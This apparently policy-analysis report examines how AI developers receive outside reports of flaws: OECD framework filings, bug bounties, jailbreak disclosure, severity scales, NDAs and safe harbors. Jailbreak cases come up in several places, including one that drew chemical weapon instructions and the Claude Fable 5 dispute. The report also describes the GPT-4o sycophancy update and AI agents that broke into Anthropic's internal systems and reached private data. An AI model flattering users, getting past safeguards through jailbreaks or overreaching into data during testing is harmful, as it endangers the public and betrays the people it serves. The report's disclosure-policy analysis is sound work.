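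The researcher in the earlier example has found a data leak, a jailbreak and biased ratings of job applicants. A company could tick "receiving", "always" for academics and "paid rewards", and the researcher would still not know which of the three reports it would accept. They could learn that only from the linked policy or from whatever the company chose to write in the text boxes.

### Who has filed

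As of 30 November, the OECD's public list had 25 reports dated 2025 and 35 dated 2026. Much of the growth came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026. No French organisation filed in 2025, but ten did in 2026, including the Paris transport operator RATP. A South Korean preparatory school filed in both years.

Despite the increase, nine of the 25 organisations from 2025 had no new report under their own name, including Amazon, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, though the report from TELUS may also cover its sister entry, TELUS Digital. New participants have also been slow to file. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 57 organisations had pledged to use version 2.0 by the time it launched. About 20 of those that the OECD named had filed by the end of November. The OECD accepts reports at any time, so the rest are not formally late, but they missed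 the 1 September cut-off for its next review.

Seven of the 16 companies that made the White House commitments have filed at least once.

| White House companies | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce | Filed | Filed |
| Google | Filed | Probably filed |
| Amazon | Filed | No report listed |
| Cohere | No report listed | Filed |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | No report listed | No report listed |

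That makes six companies in 2025 and five or six in 2026. The 2026 count depends on whether Google is the US organisation whose name is missing from the list. The 2025 list also has one unnamed US organisation, which is Google, because the entry has the same publication date as Google's report, 18 April, and the Japanese ministry includes Google among the 25 participants. The unnamed 2026 entry is probably Google's too, but no comparable evidence confirms it.

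Nine of the 16 companies have never filed a response. This does not break the White House commitments, which do not mention the questionnaire. It also does not mean that the companies ignore outside reports. Wang and colleagues gave points for bounties to Adobe, Inflection and Meta, which have not filed, but none to Salesforce and Cohere, which have. Meta's absence is still surprising, because it helped to shape the questionnaire.

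The ten companies that made only the Seoul commitments are missing from the list of reports. Mistral AI helped design the framework and later pledged to complete version 2.0, but had no report on the list by the end of November. China is not an OECD member, so the Chinese companies may not be eligible.

### A light form or checkable answers

The OECD's main argument for a light form is that more organisations will complete it. At the launch of version 2.0, OECD deputy secretary-general Yasushi Masaki said the simpler process would help small and medium-sized enterprises in particular. A firm with eight employees may have no security team and may never have received an outside report about its AI. If the form required a year's statistics on such reports, the firm would have little to enter and might not complete the rest.

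Filling in the form can also help the company. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said that preparing a report had improved coordination between departments. To answer question 3B, for example, someone has to find out where reports about a chatbot's behaviour should go, which some companies may not have decided. A small company might also learn about safe harbor from the options in question 4.

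Tick-boxes also give companies a shared vocabulary. Ema and colleagues found that companies used common words such as "safety" and "transparency" in different senses, and that many interviewees did not understand what information some questions required. According to Bogen and colleagues, the first-round reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen of the 24 they studied described practices across the whole company, ten mixed this with information about particular models, and one concentrated on models. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributed the wide variation in answers partly to the unstructured form. Tick-boxes should reduce these differences, so they can make the answers easier to compare as well as the form easier to complete.

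Ticked boxes are comparable only if they stand for similar things. A company that pays $100 for minor security bugs and one that pays $50,000 for a dangerous jailbreak would both tick "paid rewards". Bogen and colleagues want the framework to have stronger verification, which would help with false answers but not with true answers that are too general to be useful. For outside reporting, overly general answers may be the more common problem.

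Companies have resisted being ranked. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, and some objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple rankings could discourage companies, and that audits might work better outside the framework. The objection has some merit for outside reports of flaws. A company that makes reporting easy will probably receive more reports than one that hides its contact address, so a raw count could make the better company look worse.

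The OECD could still get most of the missing information without a ranking or an audit by asking which kinds of flaw a company accepts, whether its safe harbor covers safety testing, how soon it promises to reply, and what its highest reward is. Anyone could compare the answers with the company's published policy, and a researcher could test the promised reply time by sending a report, as Adam Jones did in 2024. Figures for reports received and flaws fixed would be harder to collect, because companies would first have to agree on what counts as one report.

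The OECD already asks for some figures. Version 2.0 has an optional question about how much staff time and money an organisation spends on compliance. Another asks whether it publishes statistics on how people use its AI. Similar optional questions on outside reporting, labelled as only for large model developers, would place no burden on the firm with eight employees.

Because filing is voluntary, the OECD has reason to worry that more demanding questions could drive away some of the few large developers that take part. But keeping the form light has not brought in other large companies such as Apple, IBM, Meta and Nvidia. All four can spare someone for the three to four hours that the first version was supposed to take, so the form's length probably isn't what keeps them away.

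## What companies told the OECD

Nine large companies that filed reports with the OECD in 2025 answered its questions on outside reporting very differently. Eight mentioned a reporting channel for outsiders, and six mentioned rewards. Only four made clear that anyone could report, and three named a kind of problem other than a security vulnerability. One company gave a figure for its bounty, and none mentioned legal protection for researchers.

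### Nine companies compared

Six of the companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, are American and had already promised to encourage outsiders to report flaws when they made the White House commitments. The Japanese technology companies Fujitsu and NEC and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS made neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. Eight of the nine companies filed their reports in April 2025, and Amazon filed in October.

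The table shows how the companies answered questions 1(a) to 1(f), which are about identifying risks and include the two main questions on outside reporting. "Not stated" means that a company did not address the point in those answers, though it may have done so later in its report or in a policy on its website.

| Company | Channel for outsiders | Open to anyone | Reward | Problems beyond security | Figures on reports or rewards | Legal protection |
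|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None | Not stated |
| Salesforce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from customers | Over $23 million invested in its bounty | Not stated |
| Google | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Yes, from users | None | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Unclear | None | Not stated |
| Amazon | Yes | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | None | Not stated |
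| Anthropic | Yes, with details on its website | Not stated | Yes, with details on its website | Unclear | None | Not stated |
| Fujitsu | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Unclear | None | Not stated |
| TELUS | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Unclear | None | Not stated |
| NEC | Unclear | Not stated | No | Not stated | None | Not stated |

A "yes" for problems beyond security means that the company named at least one such problem, such as inaccurate output. Microsoft, Anthropic, Fujitsu and TELUS used broader terms such as "incidents", which also appear in the OECD's questions. These terms could cover biased answers, but a company could also use them to mean only security problems.

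NEC described "a security incident escalation mechanism" but did not say who can use it. It may be a procedure for staff, because NEC mentioned the same escalation rules later in its report, when the OECD asked how it keeps internal records of incidents.

In question 1(d), the OECD asked whether an organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. All nine companies gave a plain "yes", so NEC, which has no rewards, gave the same answer as OpenAI, which listed a bounty and a form for reporting bad model behaviour. The free-text answers are harder to compare, but they show this difference.

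### Where outsiders can send a report

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, was clearest about who may report. It told the OECD that "customers, partners, and the general public" can report incidents and vulnerabilities through a security e-mail address or its bug bounty. But it wrote this under question 1(f), and under 1(e), which asks about access to reporting channels and about incentives, it discussed only the metrics it uses to evaluate models. Anyone who compared companies on 1(e) alone would have concluded that Salesforce offered outsiders no reporting channels or incentives.

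OpenAI's answer was the most useful to someone with a flaw to report. OpenAI said that researchers, users and others could report issues, and gave web addresses for its disclosure policy, its model behaviour feedback form and its bounty on Bugcrowd. It did not describe what happens to a report after it is sent.

Microsoft told the OECD that outsiders report problems through a portal run by the Microsoft Security Response Center, where expert teams triage each report. If a report is serious enough, response specialists assemble a team to find the root cause, reduce the harm and tell the people affected. Staff usually review the case afterwards and use what they learned to make longer-term improvements. Microsoft built this process for conventional software over about two decades and now applies it to AI. It also said that it uses the ISO/IEC standards for handling vulnerability reports. This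 is good evidence of standardised reporting for security vulnerabilities, though the standards don't give companies a common way to judge a biased answer.

Fujitsu and TELUS have channels that are open to the public but not designed specifically for AI flaws. Fujitsu accepts reports of product vulnerabilities from security researchers, and has an online enquiry form and a hotline. TELUS said that any customer or individual could report AI incidents through its support lines. A person without technical training would probably find a support line easier to use than Bugcrowd. However, CISA warns in its advice to companies that support staff may overlook such reports. Staff who usually handle billing questions may not know what to do with a report of a jailbreak.

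TELUS also invites the public to test AI systems at events, and gave a September 2024 conference as an example. It calls the method purple teaming, in which people with different kinds of expertise look for weaknesses together and then work on fixing them. Such an event can bring in people who would never join a bounty platform, but it doesn't help someone who finds a flaw after it ends.

Google and Amazon wrote less about how to report. Google described its "close relationship with the security research community" and its reward programme, but did not say whether people outside that community could use the programme. Amazon began its list of "reporting mechanisms" with automated systems that stop millions of threats a day and a team that tracks dozens of groups of attackers. Amazon uses these to detect attacks itself, so they do not give outsiders a way to report flaws. It then mentioned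 bug bounties and coordinated disclosure programmes for "security experts" in half a sentence.

### Who offers rewards

All six American companies mentioned a bug bounty. Of the other three, NEC reported "No incentive program to disclose vulnerabilities", while Fujitsu and TELUS did not mention rewards, so it is unclear whether they offer any.

This division matches the White House commitments exactly, but the commitments may not be the cause. Google told the OECD that its reward programme had run continuously since November 2010, more than 12 years before it made the commitments. OpenAI's bounty also predates its commitments. Another possible explanation is that NEC and Fujitsu sell mostly to businesses and public bodies, so fewer members of the public use their AI. But Salesforce also sells mainly to businesses, and it has a bounty. Nine companies are too few to show which explanation is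 right, especially since they all chose to file reports.

NEC offers no rewards for reporting flaws. This doesn't break its pledge, because the Hiroshima Code only encourages organisations to consider rewards. NEC's short answer is more informative than several of the longer ones, because researchers who read it know not to expect payment.

The companies also counted different things as incentives. Microsoft included bounties, which it had extended to AI products, and public thanks through a recognition programme for researchers and a conference called BlueHat. Recognition can matter to someone building a career in security. OpenAI listed its Cybersecurity Grant Program, which funds research on protecting AI systems. Grants support work proposed in advance, so the program would not reward a user who had already found a flaw and wanted to report it.

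Salesforce gave the only figure, saying it had invested more than $23 million in its bounty programme to date. It did not say how many reports the money paid for, how many years it covered, or how much of it related to AI. Because Salesforce said "invested", the figure might also include the cost of running the programme.

It is also unclear how much of that money went to uninvited outsiders, because Salesforce described three uses of the bounty and only the last is third-party reporting. In one answer, it said that it encourages its employees to report vulnerabilities through the bounty. In another, it said that it had used the bounty to engage experts for penetration tests, in which they try to break into a system. It then said that the general public could use the programme too.

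Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce a zero because they found no statement that its bounty covered AI. Salesforce's report to the OECD makes it likely that the bounty accepts reports about AI, though it does not say so outright. In an answer about testing its AI, Salesforce described bounties as a good way to catch harms that testers miss before launch. It also said that its AI services were part of its vulnerability management. The report does not show that the researchers made a mistake, because Salesforce filed it after their cut-off date of December 2024.

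### Reports about what a model says

OpenAI's feedback form accepts reports of models behaving in "unexpected or unwanted ways", which is broad enough to cover jailbreaks, biased ratings of job applicants and sycophancy. OpenAI's report appeared on the OECD's site on 15 April 2025, ten days before the company released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The form was a suitable place to complain about that update, but the report contains no figures on how much people use the form or how often OpenAI acts on what they send.

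OpenAI's answer listed the form and the bounty together without explaining that the bounty excluded most problems with model behaviour. OpenAI did not claim to pay for both kinds of report, and the bounty's rules were one click away, but a reader could easily assume that it paid for both.

Google collects reports of problems other than security flaws through its apps, which encourage people to rate answers with a thumbs up or down and, where appropriate, to add comments. Its teams monitor this feedback on quality and safety, and can quickly block content that someone flags as illegal. Millions of people can report a bad answer this way without knowing what a vulnerability is. The feedback tools would be much less useful to the researcher who tested several hundred pairs of CVs, because the bias shows up only across the whole set, and a thumbs down on one rating would look like a complaint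 about one applicant.

Salesforce has similar buttons for customers to mark an answer as inaccurate or inappropriate. It also gives customers a detailed record of their prompts, the model's responses and any user feedback to use when reporting problems. This record could help when staff cannot reproduce a bad answer, but only customers have it.

Suppose the researcher with the data leak, the jailbreak and the biased CV ratings had only these nine answers to go on. The researcher could fairly easily report the data leak to most of the companies. For the other two flaws, only OpenAI's answer linked directly to a form that clearly accepts them. The researcher could call a TELUS support line or use Fujitsu's enquiry form, but without any assurance that either company wanted such a report. For the remaining companies, the researcher would have to read policies that the answers mention or link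 to, and would find that not all of them accept such reports. Google told the OECD that it encourages reports of "issues in our AI products", but Piao and colleagues found that by August 2025 its rules excluded jailbreaks.

### Invited testers and other companies

Question 1(f) covers outside experts and third-party reports. Four of the nine companies answered it mainly or entirely by describing people they had chosen to work with.

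| Company | What it offered in reply to question 1(f) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Yes", with a reference to its answer on red-teaming |
| Google | Trusted testers, outside evaluators, a research fund and an agreement to share information with other developers |
| Amazon | Partnerships with governments and universities, industry forums, and internal and external red-teamers |
| NEC | Penetration tests, including by teams from its own corporate group |
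| Anthropic | References to its website for both outside evaluations and outside reports |
| Microsoft | Outside experts, then its portal for researchers |
| Salesforce | Outside experts, then separate channels for customers and the public |
| Fujitsu | Outside experts, then a web form and a hotline |
| TELUS | Outside testers, then its support lines |

OpenAI's answer on red-teaming mostly covers outsiders that the company chose or agreed to work with. Before launching GPT-4o, it used more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. It also worked with the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and with two independent testing groups, METR and Apollo Research. Only the last sentence of the answer mentions uninvited outsiders, namely good-faith security researchers who test through the bounty.

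Google described tests of its Gemini 1.5 model by outside groups, including a government body. The groups designed their own methods, which gave them some independence from Google. Some worked full time and others one or two days a week. Google did not say in this answer where people outside these groups could report flaws they noticed while using Gemini.

NEC uses "external" even more broadly. Its "independent external testing" can include tests by an in-house team or a team from another NEC group company, as long as the testers are not part of the project. Such testers may well find flaws the developers missed, but they are the developers' colleagues, so their testing is very different from third-party reporting. NEC also said that outside parties assess the security of its generative AI.

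Google and Amazon also cited information sharing between companies in their answers to 1(f). Google cited the agreement among Frontier Model Forum members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, and Amazon named the forum as a place where developers share findings. Anthropic cited the same agreement under question 4(f), where it fits better because that question is about sharing information on incidents with others. Such sharing could spread a report that one company has already received, but it does not give researchers a way to submit one.

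OpenAI, Google and Amazon had all mentioned their bounties in response to the previous question, 1(e), so these answers do not show that the companies were hiding a lack of reporting channels.

### What the companies left to links

Anthropic's report was 10 pages long and Microsoft's was 60, according to the annex to the study by Bogen and colleagues. Only one of the 24 reports listed there was shorter than Anthropic's. MGOIT, a Romanian firm in the smallest size class, wrote 22 pages.

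Anthropic's response was short because the company answered most questions by naming a section of its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it describes its safety practices. For outside reporting and bug bounties, it referred readers to the "Post-Deployment Monitoring" section. Readers can learn little more from the answer itself than that such programmes exist.

The Hub contains much more. In an undated document with text from that section, Anthropic describes several ways for third parties to report "potential security vulnerabilities and other safety issues", including a public disclosure policy with a form for security vulnerabilities and a private bug bounty. If the table included this text, Anthropic would get a clear "yes" for problems beyond security, and its answers would look much more like OpenAI's. Anthropic's OECD report mentioned "incentive programs such as bug bounties"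 but left out the limitation that its bounty was private.

Companies have good reasons to answer with links. A company that describes its programmes in one place has less to update and is less likely to contradict itself. The OECD also came to favour links and asks for them in version 2.0. Readers who want to report a flaw may find the company's own page more useful than a summary written months earlier.

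Anthropic's 2025 report to the OECD refers readers to web pages that can change after the report is published. The company's page on voluntary commitments, for example, now explains how it complies with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI that did not exist in April 2025. Readers would have to find an old copy of the page to learn what Anthropic was telling governments about outside reports at the time. This makes the 2025 report a poor record of how Anthropic kept its promises, even though the company may have been as open as the others.

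Other companies also left important details out of their answers to the OECD. Amazon referred readers to the security appendix of its safety framework for advanced models. Google mentioned a review of its reward programme in 2024 but gave no totals from it. Microsoft said it had extended its bounties to AI products but did not list the products or the rewards.

None of the nine answers mentions legal protection, though those policies could include it too. OpenAI came closest to mentioning it, writing that "responsible red teaming is permitted and encouraged" for good-faith security researchers through its bounty. That statement permits testing but is not a safe harbor.

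### The OECD's analysis of the answers

The OECD published its analysis of the first reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025. It presents "preliminary insights" from 20 organisations and could not cover Amazon or four others that filed later in the year. However, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes it as an analysis of all 25 reports from the first round.

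The OECD said in its press release that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and using AI to study how models behave. It said leading companies increasingly saw value in sharing information about how they manage risk, but that watermarks and other technical ways of showing where content came from were still uncommon outside some large firms. The press release does not mention bug bounties or reports from outsiders.

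The OECD also found that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly in assessing risks to society. This is plausible, since large firms can afford specialists that small ones can't. But the comparison is weak, because 15 of the 20 organisations were large by the size classes that Bogen and colleagues list. Two were medium-sized, one of them a preparatory school, and three were very small.

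Company size also does little to explain the answers on outside reporting. All nine companies in the table are large, yet their incentives range from a bounty backed by more than $23 million to none. Two of the companies that mentioned no rewards were clearer than Microsoft or Google about letting the general public report problems. A company can have advanced model evaluations and still tell outsiders little about how to report a flaw.

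The later study by Bogen and colleagues, which Brookings published in January 2026, found that the format made reports hard to compare and recommended making clearer whom they are for. Uncertainty about the audience could explain some of the differences between the nine answers. OpenAI's web addresses would help someone who wants to report a flaw, while Microsoft's account of its procedures would suit an official checking whether the company handles flaw reports properly. Amazon's description of its defences against attackers seems better suited to reassuring customers. No one company's answer would give a reader all three kinds of information.

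### The second round, in October 2026

On 2 October 2026 the OECD published 31 reports, including Cohere's first and new ones from Anthropic, Fujitsu, Microsoft, NEC, OpenAI, Salesforce and TELUS. Amazon's latest answers are still those from October 2025. The comparison above does not cover what companies wrote in the 2026 reports.

The 2025 answers are partly out of date. By October 2026, OpenAI had opened its Safety Bug Bounty, and Anthropic had replaced its unpaid programme for security reports with a bounty.

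Under the new form, Salesforce can no longer answer a question about incentives by citing its metrics, and Anthropic has to tick boxes as well as refer people to its website. NEC had stated plainly that it had no incentive programme, but its answer would now be just "not applicable" unless it explained further elsewhere.

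## Why there is still no common way to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models still has to report it to each company separately. The companies differ in who may report, what form the report takes, how they judge severity and what the researcher may say afterwards. Parts of a common system appeared in 2026, including a shared reporting form and a draft severity scale. But at launch the form could deliver reports to only a few organisations, and the scale covers only hacking.

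### Finding the right address

Suppose the jailbreak makes chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) help with a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic have run bounties for such jailbreaks, but to take part, the researcher would have to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Otherwise, the researcher could use Anthropic's e-mail address for jailbreaks or OpenAI's form, which offers no payment.

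But a report sent to a general address may not reach the right team. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing nonprofit FAR.AI, wrote the AI Frontiers article on jailbreak disclosure. They say they have had to contact people they knew inside companies to draw attention to their findings, but most researchers have no such contacts.

Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal, but they could not describe the method that produced it, and they received no acknowledgement. SpaceXAI gives an e-mail address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated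 reply. This is one case, and staff may have acted on the report without writing back.

Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know which reporting routes existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. As a result, some people post jailbreaks on social media, where anyone can use them before the companies respond.

### Describing the jailbreak

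Each company also asks for different information. Among the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, Anthropic's form had five required fields, Google's had eight or nine, and OpenAI's safety form had six to nine. OpenAI's safety form sorts problems by the harm they cause, while Google's sorts them by the type of flaw, so a researcher can't just copy answers from one to the other.

Most of the forms also lack fields for details that companies need. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. A person might use Claude on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product, such as Cursor, and the flaw might appear in only one of them. Most systems collected only the model's name or left everything else to an open text box. Adding fields would speed up triage but could put people off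 reporting.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. On 1 July 2026 they released a demonstration of FLARE-AI, an open-source form that anyone can use to report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and people see only the questions that apply to their case. Because it accepts every kind of flaw, the researcher in the earlier example could use it to report both the biased CV ratings and the jailbreak.

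FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, so their staff would not have to retype them. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. But at launch, FLARE-AI could send reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, the researcher would get a finished report and a list of organisations that should receive it, but would have to send it themselves.

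### Judging how serious it is

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, a leading model, over a jailbreak whose severity was disputed. Within days of the model's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic then cut off all public access until July.

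Anthropic described the problem as a possible narrow jailbreak for which it had only "verbal evidence". The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read a copy of the White House's report at Anthropic's request and concluded that Fable 5 was "working as intended" for defensive security work. She said Anthropic was not paying her. Willison (2026) quotes these comments from an article in The Atlantic.

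The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for comparing their judgements. Anthropic published its draft scale for cyber jailbreaks when it restored access to Fable 5, and CNAS had proposed criteria of its own a few days earlier. The two overlap considerably:

| What the assessor considers | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How much danger the jailbreak adds | Gain over an attacker's existing tools | Danger of what the model provides, including whether people could already get it elsewhere |
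| How widely it works | Number of attack tasks or targets | One prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields |
| How easily others can get it | Ease of finding the technique | Number of people who can obtain or reproduce it |
| How much work an attacker must do | Effort needed to turn it into a working attack | No separate criterion |
| What kind of use it survives | No separate criterion | A single exchange, a longer conversation, or a long task by an AI agent |

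A jailbreak scores lower on Anthropic's scale if a trusted reporter has kept it secret than if it is already public. This makes sense for measuring danger, because fewer attackers can use a secret technique. But if companies based rewards on the same score, a researcher who responsibly kept a method secret could earn less than one whose method had leaked. Anthropic has announced no rewards for the programme that uses the scale, so the problem has not yet arisen there.

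Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, so it would not help with the biological jailbreak. CNAS's criteria could cover it, but they are only a proposal. Microsoft has its own severity table for AI flaws. AI Frontiers says a flaw one developer puts in its top category "might barely raise an eyebrow" at another. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers, says companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity.

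Companies have an incentive to give jailbreaks low severity scores, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a more serious finding can bring them more money and attention. A published severity scale would let a third party check both judgements.

### Reaching every affected company

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find a security vulnerability that affects several AI services to "submit separate reports to each affected organization". This gives every company a chance to investigate, but the person who found the flaw has to contact them all. Anthropic also promises in its bounty policy never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations.

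AI Frontiers says that the NDAs for jailbreak bounties do not clearly allow a participant to tell a second company about a jailbreak that also works on that company's model. A researcher who joined OpenAI's biology bounty before contacting anyone else might therefore need OpenAI's permission to warn Google.

A coordinator could take over some of this work. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC specialists review each report and arrange disclosure with the affected companies if they think it is justified. They can also issue CVE identifiers. This is the closest thing to a common route in 2026, and it uses a process software companies already know. But CVE identifiers are for security vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak might not qualify, and the biased CV ratings almost certainly would not.

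If the researcher told OpenAI about the biological jailbreak, OpenAI could warn Google through the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement, and the researcher wouldn't have to report it twice. But OpenAI would first have to understand the report and decide to pass it on, and the researcher would have no public way to check whether it did. Companies outside the Forum may hear nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Those figures would show whether companies were sharing reports, but someone whose first e-mail went unanswered would still need another way to report the flaw.

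Companies have been more willing to cooperate on ordinary software bugs. At the end of June 2026, the Linux Foundation and more than 20 founding members, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, a shared platform for disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software. Infosecurity's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* reported that its founders expected it to start operating within about three months.

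In August, a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published draft guidelines for a confidential channel for reporting AI security incidents and misbehaving agents. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The channel is for organisations, so it would do little to help an independent researcher who has found a jailbreak.

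### Getting an answer

Anthropic's three-day deadline for acknowledging security reports does not cover the jailbreaks that its bounty policy tells people to report by e-mail. A researcher who reports a bug in Anthropic's login page could expect a reply within three days, but no deadline applies if the report is about a jailbreak involving biological weapons.

Outsiders also know little about how many reports companies receive. None of the nine large companies gave a count in the OECD answers compared earlier, and Anthropic's bounty policy contains no promise to publish one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say policymakers and the public cannot see how quickly companies respond. Even a simple yearly table of jailbreak reports received, confirmed and fixed would help, though it would not be a good way to rank companies.

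Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help people prove negligence in court, and argues that this gives companies a reason to ignore reports. But an unanswered e-mail is also a record, and it could look worse in court than a prompt reply and a fix. AI Frontiers offers no direct evidence that fear of liability led SpaceXAI or any other company to leave a report unanswered, and understaffing could also explain the lack of replies.

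### Publishing safely

Embargoes on ordinary software bugs are temporary, but the NDAs for jailbreak bounties can last indefinitely. A researcher must therefore either promise silence or stay out of the programme.

| Programme | What a participant may disclose |
|---|---|
| OpenAI biology bounty | The NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | Nothing outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
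| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Findings, once the researcher and Anthropic have agreed on timing; no NDA |

Companies have good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret. If someone published the full prompt before a fix, others could use it to obtain dangerous instructions, some of which would remain dangerous after the fix. But this does not justify banning participants from saying, a year after the fix, that a model had a serious flaw. Moussouris asked why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Some participants presumably sign for the money and access, but other capable researchers may stay away.

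Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that nine allowed public disclosure. OpenAI's safety form, where many unpaid jailbreak reports would go, was not one of the nine. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously, which matters to researchers who fear losing their accounts.

### Legal protection for testers

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. The proposal drew on the promises that software companies make to security researchers, but extended them to safety problems such as harmful answers. Some of the group later tried out their ideas about reporting with hundreds of red-teamers at DEF CON, a hacking conference.

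Stanford CRFM reported that 34 authors repeated the call for protection in March 2025, this time adding proposals for common reporting and coordination. HackerOne backed the effort, Cohen and Sherrets wrote in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. In 2026, HackerOne produced the AI safe harbor that companies can adopt.

Anthropic's bounty policy offers a safe harbor but leaves out much of the 2024 proposal. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether a person acted in good faith, and it says nothing about keeping that person's account open. The promise covers research on "vulnerabilities," but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, so someone who e-mails a jailbreak at Anthropic's invitation can't be certain that the safe harbor applies.

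In May 2026, the AI safe harbor field was blank in HackerOne's record of the policy. This suggests that Anthropic had not adopted HackerOne's safe harbor for the bounty, though a blank field is weak evidence.

OpenAI's 2025 statement to the OECD permitted responsible red-teaming but promised no legal protection. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers. A safe harbor limited to those programmes would not cover jailbreaks, the same gap as in Anthropic's safe harbor. AI Frontiers also notes that asking a model for harmful answers still breaks developers' usage policies.

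Even if these companies never sue anyone for testing a chatbot, a researcher has to decide beforehand whether to take the risk, and a student who needs the account for other work may not test at all.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute over a security test in October 2026 raised the question of who decides whether a tester followed the rules. Cathedral, a security firm founded months earlier by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) reported in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through other companies' business software. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

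Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The company also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day.

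Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic accused it of not fully following the bounty's rules, not disclosing everything it had done and exaggerating the threat to national security, according to a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's coverage, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good practice. It had also told the software suppliers about the vulnerabilities without publicly naming the suppliers.

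The Washington Post asked Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's draft report. Stamos thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His opinion supports the value of the finding but doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules.

Anthropic's policy allows researchers to exploit a vulnerability only as far as needed to prove that it exists. They should avoid opening data, and must report any that they open by accident. Salary details and Slack messages seem more than Cathedral needed to prove that a route was open, so Anthropic's complaint is plausible. But the published accounts leave out which rule Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke, how many records the agents opened and whether anyone intended them to. An AI agent exploring a system on its own may open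 files that its operators did not choose.

The rules on suppliers' software were not entirely clear either. The disclosure programme that Anthropic closed in May excluded systems run by third parties. The bounty policy that replaced it does not repeat this exclusion, and says that Anthropic may pay $100 for vulnerabilities that third parties fix.

Under the safe harbor, Anthropic alone decides whether Cathedral acted in good faith, even though Anthropic is a party to the dispute. Cathedral has raised $160 million and can afford lawyers. An independent researcher in the same position would have far more to fear from an unfavourable decision, even if it never led to a lawsuit.

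### The clearinghouse proposal

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes that each company could make now. Companies would accept jailbreak reports all year, covering biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, and publish their criteria for judging them. Ideally, researchers who disagreed with a score could appeal to an independent expert. NDAs would still protect full prompts and harmful answers, but would let researchers warn governments and other affected companies, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay.

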